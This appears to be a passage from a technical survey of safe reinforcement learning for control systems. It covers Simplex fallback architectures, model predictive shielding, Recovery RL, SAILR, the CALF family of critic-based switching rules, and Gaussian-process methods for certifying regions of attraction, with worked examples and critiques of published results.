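*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) applies the same principle to groups of robots that must not collide. Each robot tracks functions h that are positive inside the recoverable region and zero at its edge. For each h, it calculates λ, the most that h could fall in one step if the robot and its neighbours all took their worst actions. The fallback takes over when any h drops below its λ and returns control only when every h exceeds mλ, where m is greater than 1. Because λ is calculated from h's rate of change at the current state, the margin is reliable only if that rate hardly worsens within a step.

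Ramakrishna and colleagues avoid abrupt switches by mixing the outputs of the two controllers, in proportions that reinforcement learning adjusts. In their tests, a small camera-steered car left the track 60% less often with the mixture than with the neural network alone. But the proof by induction does not cover mixed actions. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, averaging their commands may send the car straight into it. A designer could restore the proof by testing the mixed action against R. Ramakrishna and colleagues recommend their method only for limits that the system is allowed to break occasionally.

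### Sensor error and delay

When measurements are inexact, the rule can accept an action only if it is safe from every state that fits the measurement. Suppose the vehicle's speed reading may be 0.5 m/s too low, its distance reading may be 0.5 metres too high, and its brakes take 0.1 seconds to respond. The true speed could be 10.5 m/s, rising to 11 m/s after the burst of acceleration. The vehicle would cover 1.075 metres while accelerating, 1.1 metres before the brakes respond and 12.1 metres while braking. With another 0.5 metres for the distance error, the rule must require about 14.8 metres instead of 12.05.

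Some errors come from what the sensors miss. Phan and colleagues' rover has 32 distance sensors around its edge, and an obstacle could protrude undetected between two of them. Phan and colleagues assume that it protrudes by at most one centimetre and add that to the required distance, so the guarantee depends on the shape of the obstacles. Mehmood and colleagues assume that each robot senses its neighbours' positions and speeds accurately.

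### Testing recoverability online

A designer who computes R beforehand must cover every state the system might visit. The standard exact method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of state variables (Goodall, 2026, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*). A grid with 100 points per variable has 100 million points for four variables and a trillion for six. If a robot must handle unfamiliar places, the positions of obstacles must also be state variables, which makes the grid larger still.

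Bastani's method, model predictive shielding, tests only the state the system is about to enter. At each step, a simulator applies the learned policy's action once and then runs the fallback for up to N steps. The method accepts the action if the simulated system avoids unsafe states and reaches a small invariant set, which it provably never leaves under the fallback. For a walking robot, the fallback would bring the robot to a stop, and the invariant set might consist of states close to standing still.

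The induction still holds because, if the fallback reaches the invariant set in k steps from some state, it reaches it in k − 1 steps from the next one. The fallback therefore never moves from a state that passes the test to one that fails. Only the invariant set needs a proof in advance, and Bastani obtains one from a level set of a quadratic function. Outside that set, the fallback can be any controller, including another policy trained by reinforcement learning, because the simulation checks each time whether it works. If the simulation runs out of time, the rule can reject the action without losing the guarantee.

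Bastani tested this on a simulated cart that must move right while keeping a pole upright. Without a shield, the learned policy was safe in runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, but its measured safety fell almost to zero in runs of 1,000 steps. The shielded version stayed at 100%. The theorem does not strictly cover this experiment, because the proof that the set is invariant requires polynomial dynamics and Bastani replaced the cart's real equations with a polynomial approximation.

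The method also needs an exact, deterministic simulator. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends it to systems with random disturbances, but Goodall objects that its heuristics break the guarantee. Another extension samples many random futures, which takes a lot of computation when failures must be very rare. Showing with 95% confidence that an action fails less than once in 10,000 times takes about 30,000 simulated runs without a failure, and the simulator has to repeat them at every step.

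Goodall learns a model of the dynamics from data and uses the model's uncertainty to calculate a range of states that the system will very probably stay within. The rule accepts an action if the fallback would recover the system with probability at least 1 − ε(t). The designer chooses the allowances ε(t) so that they add up to the total risk. To limit the probability of failure to 5% over 500 steps, each test has to be right with probability 99.99%. The proof assumes that the designer already has a fallback that keeps the system within a known set under any disturbance or sensor noise. This is a strong assumption when the dynamics are unknown, particularly since the method models sensor noise as Gaussian, which has no upper limit.

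### Learned estimates of danger

When a robot works from camera images, there may be neither a simulator nor a formula for R. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains a neural network to estimate the probability that the robot will later violate a constraint if it takes a given action now. When the estimate exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy trained to minimize this estimated risk acts instead.

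The network must be trained on some violations before it can predict them. Thananjeyan and colleagues collect these in advance under supervision, for example by steering a simulated robot into the nearest wall. In a task where a robot arm must pull one block from among others without toppling any, 1,000 recorded steps were enough, and performance dropped sharply with fewer.

In the Recovery RL experiments, each method's score was its number of successes divided by its number of violations. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method across six simulated tasks, and three times as high on a real surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images. The robot result is based on three runs per method.

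Neither property of R is certain here, because the network may rate an unsafe state as safe and the recovery policy may fail to lower the risk. The induction therefore fails, and Thananjeyan and colleagues leave formal guarantees to future work. They also observed that in most tasks the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened, so the switch had come either too late or to a policy that could not prevent the violation.

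Discounting can also weaken the risk estimate, just as it weakens limits on expected cost. For example, with a discount factor of 0.8 per step, a collision that is certain to happen in ten steps has an estimated risk of about 0.11. If the switching threshold were 0.2, the robot would not switch to the fallback controller.

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, recover part of the proof with a method called SAILR. It intervenes when the proposed action is riskier than the fallback's action in the same state by more than a threshold. For the learner, an intervention ends the run with a reward of −1. They prove that the final policy, running without interventions, fails with probability at most that of the fallback plus ε, where ε is how far the learned policy falls short of the best policy for this modified problem.

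The guarantee is therefore relative to the fallback's own failure rate. If the fallback fails in 2% of runs, the learned policy may fail in as many as 2% plus ε. The theorem doesn't require a model of the dynamics, and the fallback has to be safe only from the starting states. But designers usually can't calculate ε for a neural network, so the theorem gives them a reason to expect the method to work but no number they could rely on. Both methods estimate danger, while other switching rules use future reward.

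### Learning from refused actions

If a fallback controller overrides a policy's action during training and the policy receives no penalty, the policy has no incentive to stop proposing that action. Phan and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated pendulum in 2019. Whenever some policies proposed an unrecoverable action, the fallback's action replaced it and the policies trained on the replacement. After a million training steps, these policies proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, on average within about 15 steps. Other policies received a large penalty for proposing an unrecoverable action, even though the system never carried it out. These policies completed all 1,000 runs of 500 steps without proposing an unrecoverable action.

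Their Neural Simplex architecture keeps training the neural network after deployment. While the fallback is in control, the network keeps computing the action it would have taken. A simulator predicts the result of that action one step ahead, and the network trains on the prediction, with a penalty if the action would have been unrecoverable. Earlier Simplex designs had treated the unverified controller as a fixed black box.

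They ran the rover from 10,000 random starting points, and the fallback stepped in on 456 runs. This produced about 71,000 retraining updates. They then tested the network without its fallback on 1,000 new runs. Before retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable action in 100 runs and reached its target in 865. After retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 runs and reached its target in 970. Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less, probably because retraining concentrates on the states where the network goes wrong. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the test gives little evidence of how the network would perform in new surroundings.

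Initial training for the artificial pancreas was deliberately stopped early. The fallback intervened in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. The switching rule has to stay in place after retraining because eight failures in 1,000 on the rover are still too many for a machine without a fallback, and no theorem limits how many failures will remain.

Later methods use the same idea in different forms. SAILR penalizes the learner with a reward of −1. Recovery RL records the outcome of the recovery policy's action as if the learner's own action had caused it. Without this relabelling, the learner rarely completed its task.

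### Path tracking with one fallback

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) presents a Simplex controller for a delivery robot that must stay within a metre of a planned path. The fallback steers towards a point on the path one metre ahead and drives at no more than 0.5 m/s, half the robot's top speed.

They estimated the fallback's recoverable region by simulation, starting it from 11,907 states on each of 100 random paths. From the states they kept, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres from the path. They shrank the region by 0.05 metres, the distance the robot can travel in one control period, and had the fallback take over at its new edge. The slowest simulated recovery took 12.45 seconds, which they used as the fallback's dwell time.

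Jäger and colleagues tested two learned policies in a more realistic simulator, 30 times on each track. On a track with square corners, a partly trained policy strayed up to 2.753 metres on its own and 0.936 metres with the fallback. A fully trained policy strayed up to 1.375 metres on its own and 0.708 metres with the fallback. With the fallback, the robot stayed within the one-metre limit in both cases but exceeded the 0.681 metres that should have been the worst case. They attribute this to sharp corners that the random paths had not included. The region they had estimated did not have the properties that the induction requires, but the margin between 0.681 metres and the limit was large enough to cover the error.

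On this track, the fallback also removed nearly all the speed gained by learning. The fully trained policy averaged 0.730 m/s on its own but only 0.492 m/s under the Simplex controller, while the fallback alone averaged 0.490 m/s. This was partly because the long dwell time, which the induction does not require, kept the fallback active for over 12 seconds after each intervention. On a gently curving track, where the learned policy seldom needed correcting, it kept its speed under the Simplex controller.

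### Several fallbacks, and regions built at run time

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026), a successor from the same group, replaces sampled starting points with reachability analysis, which computes sets that enclose every possible trajectory of the model. The method sorts paths by how sharply they curve and computes a separate region for each range of curvature. At run time, the controller identifies the curvatures on the path ahead and takes the states common to their regions as its safe region. On a nearly straight stretch, it can therefore ignore the restrictions that a tight bend would impose.

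The controller also has more than one fallback to choose from. In the experiments there were two, a slower one designed for 1 m/s and a faster one designed for 1.5 m/s. Three switching rules connect them with the unverified controller:

- The unverified controller's action is acceptable if the predicted state lies in the region of at least one fallback.
- During a recovery, control can pass from one fallback to another only if the new one has a shorter worst-case recovery time. There are finitely many fallbacks, so these switches must stop.
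- The unverified controller gets control back once the state enters a small level set around the path, with no dwell time.

The theory has two weak points. First, each region describes what happens when the curvature stays within one range, so intersecting the regions does not guarantee recovery if the curvature changes on the way, as Jäger and colleagues argue it does. A robot that starts in both regions may leave the second while it recovers under the first, and the two-matrix example in the previous section shows how badly such alternation can go. Second, they justify omitting a dwell time by calling V a common Lyapunov function, but they do not show that V decreases under the unverified controller. If it does not, the acceptance test still protects the system, but convergence does not follow.

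In simulations that used the same equations as the analysis, neither weakness caused a failure. The group reversed the unverified controller's steering for three seconds in each of 4,000 runs, on paths whose curvature changed every few metres. The robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres from the path. Predicting one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough, as the induction implies.

On the real robot, the same one-step test failed badly. The model omits wheel slip and motor response time, so the robot was often beyond recovery by the time the test rejected an action. Jäger and colleagues addressed this by predicting further ahead. The table combines their results on circular tracks for each fallback separately and, on the robot, for both together as well.

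| Prediction | Largest deviation, realistic simulator | Largest deviation, real robot | Interventions on the robot | Violations of the 1 m limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 11.44 m | 48 | 27 |
| 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m | 58 | 36 |
| 0.5 s | 0.81 m | 1.11 m | 129 | 3 |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m | 70 | 0 |

In the realistic simulator, predicting half a second ahead appeared to be enough, and on the robot it was nearly enough. The group chose the longer prediction as a margin by trial and error, and no theorem supports either figure. Wet pavement or a heavier load might require a different margin. The group proposes including slip and motor delay in the analysis, which would replace the trial and error with a proof.

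The switching rule ran fast enough for the robot. Over 81,749 decisions, it took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, within a control period of 50 milliseconds. Most of the computation happens beforehand and takes about 100 minutes on a laptop for each fallback controller.

### Does a small region make the learner useless?

A fallback can be so limited that the learner has no room to improve on it. In Bastani's cart experiment, one version of the shield had no recovery policy, so the learner had to stay inside the small invariant set at every step. The cart stayed safe but barely moved. SAILR's theory bounds the loss in performance. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step and a discount factor γ, the learned policy can fall short of the best policy by up to 2P/(1 − γ), plus ε, where P is the probability that the best policy would trigger an intervention. With γ = 0.99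 the highest possible total is 100, so a P of 5% allows a loss of 10, and a P of 50% allows a loss of 100, which guarantees nothing. Wagener and colleagues note that any method based on interventions incurs a loss of this kind.

A better fallback enlarges the region R without any change to the learner. In the running example, the rule blocked u = 0.2 at x = 0.6 because the fallback did nothing. A fallback that pushes towards zero with up to 0.2 can take the resulting state from 0.716 to 0.525, so the rule can allow the action. This fallback keeps the system safe from every permitted state, so R grows from |x| ≤ 0.707 to the whole permitted range, |x| ≤ 0.8. Testing online has a similar effect. When Bastani added the recovery policy, the cart could leave the invariant set as long as it could return, and it travelled much further, though still less far than without a shield.

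A large region does not help if the fallback undoes the learner's progress each time it acts. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that must pass through an opening in a rotating wall. The learned policy steers the robot toward the opening, but the shield repeatedly classifies this as too risky and the fallback moves the robot back outside. In some tests, ordinary shielding intervened more often as training went on because the policy learned to head straight for the goal.

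When the rule blocks an action, their planner looks five steps ahead and picks the most rewarding sequence of actions that passes only through recoverable states. If it finds none, the original fallback takes over, so the safety proof still holds. Across eight tasks with moving obstacles, this shield intervened about 21 times per run on average, compared with 90 for ordinary shielding. In the hardest task, with two thick rotating walls, ordinary shielding ended with an average return of −0.9 for one type of robot and 8.5 for the other, while the planner reached 13.0 for both.

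Banerjee and colleagues also prove that the loss from interventions shrinks in proportion to γⁿ, where n is the number of steps planned. With γ = 0.99 and five steps, that is a reduction of only 5%, so the experiments are better evidence for the planner than the theorem is. Each plan took 0.4 seconds to compute in unoptimised code, which is too slow for most robots. The method also needs a perfect deterministic model, and Banerjee and colleagues tested it only in simulation.

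Adding fallbacks has brought smaller gains so far. In the 2026 simulations, the controller with both fallbacks let the robot stray 0.439 metres on average before intervening, compared with 0.406 for the slower fallback alone and 0.392 for the faster one. On the real robot, with half a second of prediction, there were three violations in 43 interventions when both fallbacks were available and none in 86 interventions with a single fallback. The violations happened when control passed directly to the faster fallback, whose region is smaller, so a model error is more likely to put the robot outside it.

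The group's last test gave the learner the most freedom. A neural network trained on recordings of human driving steered the robot along an urban route three times, with predictions 0.6 seconds ahead. It needed about one intervention per run, none longer than 1.05 seconds, and stayed within 0.411 metres of the path. A small region did not hinder the network there. But Jäger and colleagues did not drive the same route with a fallback controller alone, so the test does not show whether the network drove any better than the fallback would have.

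## Using the learned value estimate to decide when to switch

The switching rules in the previous section need a model of the system or a network trained to recognise danger. The critic that many reinforcement learning algorithms already train alongside the policy might serve instead. It estimates the total future reward that the policy will collect from a given state. If the reward is highest at the target, a rising critic value suggests that the system is getting closer, so a switching rule can let the learned policy act while the value keeps rising.

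Pavel Osinenko and colleagues have developed this idea into a family of methods called CALF ("Critic as Lyapunov Function"). The original CALF, from 2024, constrains the critic during training. The November 2026 version of CALF-Wrapper leaves a trained policy and its critic unchanged and only decides at each step whether the policy or a fallback acts.

### From critic to Lyapunov function

Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its target and 0 afterwards. Under the best policy, its total future reward is −10 when it is ten steps away, −9 one step later, and 0 at the target. The negative of this value falls from 10 to 0, so it is a Lyapunov function. *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)* (Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues, 2024) starts from the general version of this fact. If J(s) is the lowest total future cost (negative reward) from state s, then under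 the optimal policy J falls at each step by exactly the cost of that step.

A learned critic may not have this property, because its errors can make its negative rise where the true cost would fall. Discounting can also break the property, even for a perfect critic. In a deterministic system with discount factor γ, a step that costs c changes J to (J − c)/γ, so J rises whenever c is less than (1 − γ)J. With γ = 0.99 and J = 150, a step that costs 1 raises J to about 150.5. This happens when the high-cost part of the route is still ahead.

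### CALF constrains the critic during learning

CALF tries to impose the property on the critic. After every step, it searches for the critic weights that best fit the data, subject to two constraints. The estimated future cost must be lower than the value stored at the last successful update by at least a small positive number ν. The estimate must also lie between two bounds that grow with the distance from the target. If the search succeeds, CALF stores the new weights and value, and the learner's action goes ahead. If it fails, CALF keeps the old weights and the fallback acts.

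The stored value cannot go below zero and falls by at least ν with each success, so the number of successes is limited. After the last success, only the fallback acts, so if the fallback brings the system to the target from every state, CALF does too. Limiting how often the learner may act also rules out the kind of endless alternation that made the two-matrix system unstable. Perkins and Barto counted drops in the same way to bound the time until the system reaches the target.

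Osinenko and colleagues tested CALF on a simulated wheeled robot that had to drive about 1.4 metres, past a spot where its speed dropped to 1 centimetre per second. The fallback did not take this spot into account. Over 25 repetitions of the learning process, CALF always reached the target, and in its best episodes it always drove round the spot. It also had a lower cost than the fallback. A similar learner with neither the constraints nor the fallback avoided the spot in only some repetitions, but this comparison does not show which of the two helped.

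*An agent design with goal reaching guarantees for enhancement of learning* (Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues, 2024) extended the guarantee to random systems. This version sometimes lets the learner act even after a failed update, with a probability that shrinks at every step. It learned faster than standard algorithms on six simulated tasks, though it had a working controller from the start.

The guarantee hardly restricts the learner in the short run. *A novel agent with formal goal-reaching guarantees* (2024) points out that the guarantee holds for any positive ν, and that with a small enough ν and a reasonable critic, the learner can carry out any finite sequence of actions without interruption.

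### Multi-CALF compares two critics

*Multi-CALF* (Malaniya, Bolychev and colleagues, 2025) drops the constrained updates and combines two finished policies, each with its own critic. For each critic, it stores a best value and calculates how far the current value exceeds it, as a fraction of the stored value. The learned policy may act only when its fraction is larger, and then with a probability that shrinks towards zero. The proof relies entirely on this shrinking probability, so it would work with any pair of critics.

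Dividing the improvement by the stored value gives the wrong sign when the stored value is negative, as it is in most tasks that give a negative reward at each step. If the stored value is −100 and the current one is −90, the improvement of 10 becomes −0.1, which counts against the policy.

The only test used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose returns are positive. An ordinary learned policy stood in for the one that is supposed to have a guarantee, so the experiment tested the mixing of policies but not the theorem. Under the chosen settings, the other policy could act on at most 80 of the 1,000 steps on average. The combination had an average return of 1,719, compared with 1,684 and 1,632 for the two policies alone.

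### The wrapper, step by step

CALF-Wrapper goes back to a single critic. Malaniya and colleagues posted the first version in May 2025, with two test tasks. The November 2026 version adds two more tasks, new bounds, and a set of states where the fallback always acts. By default, this set is the target set.

Let v(s) be the critic's value in state s. The wrapper begins by storing the value of the starting state. At each step t it then applies these rules in order:

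1. If the state is in the always-fallback set, the fallback acts.
2. If v(s) is at least ν above the stored value, the learned policy acts and v(s) becomes the new stored value.
3. Otherwise, the learned policy acts with probability ρ(t), and the stored value stays the same.
4. In all remaining cases, the fallback acts.

Suppose ν is 0.5, no random acceptances occur, and the critic's values on five successive steps are −10, −9, −9.3, −8.8 and −8.2. The fallback acts on the first step because −10 is itself the stored value. The learned policy acts at −9, which becomes the new stored value. The fallback acts at −9.3, which is lower than −9, and at −8.8, which is higher by only 0.2 instead of the required 0.5. The learned policy acts again at −8.2, which is higher by 0.8.

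Random acceptances allow for errors in the critic, so the learned policy can keep control when the critic's value dips briefly. The acceptance probabilities ρ(t) must have a finite sum. Malaniya and colleagues use ρ(t) = pλᵗ, with p at most 1 and λ below 1, which sums to p/(1 − λ). A constant positive probability would not work, however small, because its sum is infinite.

The wrapper takes little computation. In tests on a desktop graphics card, a decision took at most 0.27 milliseconds on average, including running the neural networks. It is fast partly because it checks the state the system has already reached instead of predicting where the proposed action would lead, as the rules in the previous section do. It therefore cannot reject a particular bad action.

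### Why the fallback eventually acts alone

The main theorem assumes that the critic never exceeds some finite number B and that, from every starting state, the fallback brings the distance to the target set to zero in the limit with probability at least 1 − ε. Under these assumptions, the wrapped system also does so from every starting state with probability at least 1 − ε.

Each acceptance under rule 2 raises the stored value by at least ν. The stored value starts at v(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, and never exceeds B, so there are at most (B − v(s₀))/ν such acceptances. The expected number of acceptances under rule 3 is at most the sum of the ρ(t), which is finite, so the actual number is finite with probability 1. So with probability 1 there is a last step on which the learned policy acts.

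Nobody can recognise that step when it happens, so the proof cannot treat it as a fresh start for the fallback. Instead, it fixes a step k and considers the runs in which the fallback acts alone from k onwards. In those runs, the system behaves as if the fallback had started in the state reached at step k, so the probability that the fallback acts alone from k and still fails is at most ε. As k grows, these runs come to include all runs except a set of probability zero, so the total probability of failure is also at most ε.

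A neural network's output may have no upper limit, so Malaniya and colleagues clip it. They clip at 0 in three of their tasks, where the reward is never positive, and at 50 in the fourth, where a robot can collect a single bonus of 50.

The proof holds even if the critic is inaccurate or its value is unrelated to the target, and random numbers below B would satisfy it equally well. The comparison with a Lyapunov function is a reason to expect good performance, but the guarantee does not depend on it, whereas a verified Lyapunov function itself proves stability.

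### What the guarantee requires and leaves out

The guarantee comes entirely from the fallback, which has to work from every state because nothing limits where the learned policy may leave the system. In the running example with the fallback u = 0, the rule based on the recoverable region blocked u = 0.2 at x = 0.6 because the fallback could not have brought the state back. The wrapper would let the learned policy take that action if the critic's value estimate had just reached a new best.

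Osinenko and colleagues suggest that a designer could establish the fallback's success rate by running it from many starting states and applying Hoeffding's inequality, a statistical bound. After about 600 runs without a failure, the designer could be 95% confident that the fallback fails in at most 5% of cases. But this is an average over the sampled starting states, and the theorem requires the same success rate from every state, including unusual ones that only the learned policy would reach.

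The theorem also sets no deadline. In the pendulum task below, ν is about 0.0155 and the critic's upper limit is 0. If the critic's value is −200 at the start, rule 2 allows up to 200/0.0155 ≈ 12,900 acceptances. An episode has 200 steps, so the theorem would permit the learned policy to act on nearly all of them.

Malaniya and colleagues derive deadlines under the stronger assumption that the fallback's expected distance from the target shrinks at a known rate. Let n be the largest possible number of acceptances under rule 2, and suppose that no random acceptance happens from step t onwards. Then the first (n + t + 1)ℓ steps must contain ℓ consecutive steps of the fallback. In the worst case, the learned policy interrupts the fallback just before it completes each stretch of ℓ steps. If the pendulum's fallback needed 100 uninterrupted steps, the deadline would be about 1.29 million steps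 even without random acceptances. At 20 steps per second, that is about 18 hours, compared with an episode length of ten seconds.

The bound on how far the system may stray is also loose. Malaniya and colleagues argued in 2025 that the distance stays within a fixed bound with probability 1 − ε, the same as for the fallback alone. They overlooked that the fallback could fail each time the system returns to it. The 2026 version accounts for these returns, and its bound on the expected distance grows in proportion to their number. With 12,900 possible acceptances, the bound is thousands of times the starting distance.

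The wrapper does not prevent constraint violations along the way. In one test task, an underwater vehicle has to reach an opening at the surface, and the fallback itself drives the vehicle straight through a contaminated zone in between. In the simulation, this only lowers the reward.

### Results on four simulated tasks

Malaniya and colleagues tested the wrapper on four tasks:

- a pendulum that has to swing up and balance;
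- a cart that has to swing up a pole and balance it near the centre of a track;
- the underwater vehicle;
- a robot that earns a bonus if it catches a moving treasure before it drives to its goal.

For each task, the experiments use a poorly trained, a partly trained and a well-trained policy from the same training run, each with its own critic. Every result is based on 100 trials, and a trial succeeds if the system ends in the target set.

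They compared six modes. The Conservative mode has no random acceptances. In the other five, p is 1 and λ is set so that, outside the always-fallback set, random acceptances alone would give the learned policy control for an average of 10% of the steps (Guarded), 35% (Moderate), 50% (Balanced), 70% (High) or 95% (Almost Open). The table shows the main results for well-trained policies.

| Task | Return, fallback alone | Return, Conservative | Return, Guarded | Success, Guarded | Success, High |
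|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −373 | −215 | −203 | 100% | 92% |
| Cart and pole | −763 | −665 | −481 | 100% | 100% |
| Underwater vehicle | −660 | −560 | −498 | 100% | 100% |
| Treasure robot | −30 | 23 | 33 | 100% | 6% |

On the pendulum, the well-trained policy alone had an average return of −341 and succeeded in 77% of trials. The Guarded mode did better than either the learned policy or the fallback alone, probably because the fallback recovered the runs in which the learned policy failed. Across the four tasks and six modes, the wrapper had a significantly higher return than the fallback in 23 of 24 comparisons, with no significant difference in the other. It significantly beat both the fallback and the learned policy in nine comparisons, all on the pendulum or the underwater vehicle.

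With poorly trained policies, the wrapper beat the fallback in only one comparison and did worse in 15. The underwater vehicle still reached the surface in every Guarded trial, but its return of −1,889 was nearly three times as negative as the fallback's. The guarantee does not cover performance, so a designer who attaches the wrapper to a bad policy may get a system that reliably reaches its goal but does so inefficiently. With partly trained policies, the wrapper did better than the fallback in 11 comparisons and worse in nine.

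The looser modes often failed to reach the target before time ran out. With the partly trained pendulum policy, success fell to 44% in the High mode and 3% in Almost Open. This is consistent with the theorem, because in Almost Open the probability of a random acceptance is still 90% at the end of a pendulum episode, so the fallback has not yet taken over. The treasure robot's High mode had almost the same average return as Guarded but reached the goal in only 6% of trials, so the failures could not have been detected from the return alone. The Conservative and Guarded modes succeeded in every trial at all three levels of training.

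The 24 comparisons provide narrower evidence than their number implies, because all six modes in a task used the same learned policy. The well-trained results come from only four policies, each from one training run. The statistical tests account for variation between starting states but not between training runs, and another run might produce a policy that combines less well with the fallback.

The treasure robot's returns also do not match the task description. At every step, the robot incurs a penalty equal to its distance from the goal. At 0.15 metres per second and 20 steps per second, these penalties total at least 32, even from the nearest starting point. A robot that collects the bonus of 50 should therefore score at most about 18, yet several modes average 34. The ranking of the modes may still be right, but the size of the gains on this task is uncertain.

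Malaniya and colleagues also trained policies with a penalty for failure that increased while more than 5% of episodes failed. Early in training, these policies succeeded in 0%, 97%, 1% and 79% of trials on the four tasks, in the order of the table. Once well trained, they succeeded in at least 99% of trials on every task without any fallback. The Guarded mode had a higher average return on all four tasks and did not need the long training.

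### How much does the critic contribute?

The Conservative mode isolates the critic's effect because it has no random acceptances, so the learned policy acts only when the critic's value estimate exceeds its previous best. On the pendulum, this mode raised the return from −373 to −215, and the Guarded mode's random acceptances added only 12 more. On the cart and pole, the Conservative mode was not significantly better than the fallback, and most of the improvement appeared only with random acceptances.

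Random acceptances work much like a timer. In the pendulum's Guarded mode, their probability starts at 1 and halves about every 14 steps, or 0.7 seconds, so the learned policy begins the swing and the fallback gradually takes over. A designer could do this without a critic. Malaniya and colleagues did not test such a timer on its own. They switched off the critic's rule only in the Conservative mode, where the fallback acts alone, so their results don't show how much the critic's rule improves on a timer.

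The threshold ν seems easy to set. Malaniya and colleagues recommend the difference between the highest and lowest reward inside the target set, which gives 0.0155 for the pendulum. In the Conservative mode with well-trained policies, they varied ν from a sixteenth of the recommended value to 1,024 times that value, and every trial succeeded. But the returns of the underwater vehicle and the treasure robot began to drop sharply at about 16 times the recommended value.

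They also added random noise to the critic. Every trial again succeeded, which is consistent with the theorem, since it holds even when the critic is wrong. When the noise had a standard deviation of 200ν, the underwater vehicle's return fell from −560 to −658, almost exactly the fallback's return. This is probably because noise can produce one high value that later values rarely exceed, so the fallback acts more often. The pendulum's return barely changed, but for that task 200ν is only about 3.1, which is small compared with returns in the hundreds.

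Independent noise is a mild test because a real critic's errors tend to persist. For example, a critic may overrate a whole region, so that the wrapper repeatedly gives control to a policy that performs badly there. The poorly trained policies, whose critics came from the same early stage of training, are closer to this case. With them, the wrapper usually did worse than the fallback alone.

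## Certifying a safe region while the dynamics are still being learned

CALF-Wrapper needs a fallback controller that works from every state. More often, designers have a controller that works near the target but do not know how far its region of attraction extends. If they know the dynamics only within error bounds, they can still certify part of this region by requiring the Lyapunov function V to decrease for every system within those bounds, as Perkins and Barto suggest. A learner can then collect data inside the certified region, tighten the bounds and certify a larger region.

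### One unknown coefficient

Suppose the designer of the running example knows its form but not its cubic coefficient θ:

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + θx(t)³ + u(t).

With u = 0, V = x² falls when |x| is below √(0.5/θ), so the largest possible θ gives the smallest region. If θ is known only to lie between 0.8 and 1.5, V is certain to fall only for |x| below 0.577. The true θ is 1, so the actual region extends to |x| = 0.707. A designer who guessed θ = 0.8 would certify all states with |x| below 0.791, but the system diverges from those between 0.707 and 0.791.

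The learner can narrow the range by observing where the system goes. Suppose it measures the next state with an error of at most 0.0166. Dividing by x³ converts this into an error in θ, so a reading at x = 0.55 determines θ to within 0.1. A reading at x = 0.1 determines it only to within 16.6, which is useless. The informative states are therefore near the edge of the certified region.

If the reading at 0.55 puts θ between 0.9 and 1.1, the region grows to 0.674, and the learner may now visit 0.67. An equally accurate reading there, again centred on the true value, enlarges the region to 0.688. Further readings of this kind cannot enlarge it beyond about 0.69.

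In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) call such a stopping point an equilibrium. The region is then the largest that the model can certify, and more data from the region would not make the model more accurate. Their method alternates between computing the region and refining the model. They prove that the region never shrinks during this process, and that it can grow only if data from inside it carry information about states outside it. In the example, the data do carry such information, because the cubic form has the same θ at 0.55 and at 0.67. On simulated control tasks, the method reached its equilibrium within a few rounds and never violated a constraint.

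### Gaussian processes

Designers rarely know the form of their model's error, so they need a way to learn an unknown function and to estimate how wrong the result might be. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of states have a joint Gaussian distribution. The designer chooses a kernel k(x, x′), which sets how strongly the values at x and x′ vary together. Common kernels make this link strong for nearby states and weak for distant ones. After some measurements, the prediction at any state x has mean μ(x) and standard deviation s(x), given by

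μ(x) = c(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y,

s(x)² = k(x, x) − c(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹c(x).

Here y lists the measured values, K contains the kernel values between measured states, c(x) contains those between x and the measured states, σ² is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix.

For example, suppose k(x, x) is 1 everywhere and the noise variance is 0.01. One measurement reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.10 at the measured state, to 0.44 at a state whose kernel value with the measured state is 0.9, and only to 0.995 at a state where that kernel value is 0.1.

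In control, the Gaussian process usually models only the error of a simpler model from physics. Let μ(x) now be the predicted next state, including the physics, and let the confidence interval be μ(x) ± βs(x), where β sets its width. If V changes by at most L_V per unit change in the state, then V falls for every dynamics inside the interval when

V(μ(x)) + L_V·β·s(x) < V(x).

### A certified region that grows

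Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016), in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*, used a continuous-time version of this test to learn the region of attraction of a fixed controller. A year later, *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* let the learner improve the controller as well. It repeats four steps:

1. Adjust the policy to lower its predicted cost, with a penalty wherever the descent test fails.
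2. Find the largest level set of V in which the new policy passes the test. If this region has shrunk, the learner can return to the previous policy, whose certificate still holds.
3. Consider the state-action pairs inside the level set that would also lead to a state inside it under every dynamics in the interval. Among these, pick the pair where the model is most uncertain.
4. Drive the system to that state with the current policy, take the action and add the result to the data.

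Step 3 resembles the switching rule of the Simplex architecture, with the certified level set as the recoverable region and the current policy as the fallback. In the running example, if θ may be as high as 1.5, the state after x = 0.5 could be as high as 0.4375 + u. To keep it below 0.577, the learner may apply an outward push u of at most 0.139. Once θ is known to lie between 0.9 and 1.1, the limit on u rises to 0.286.

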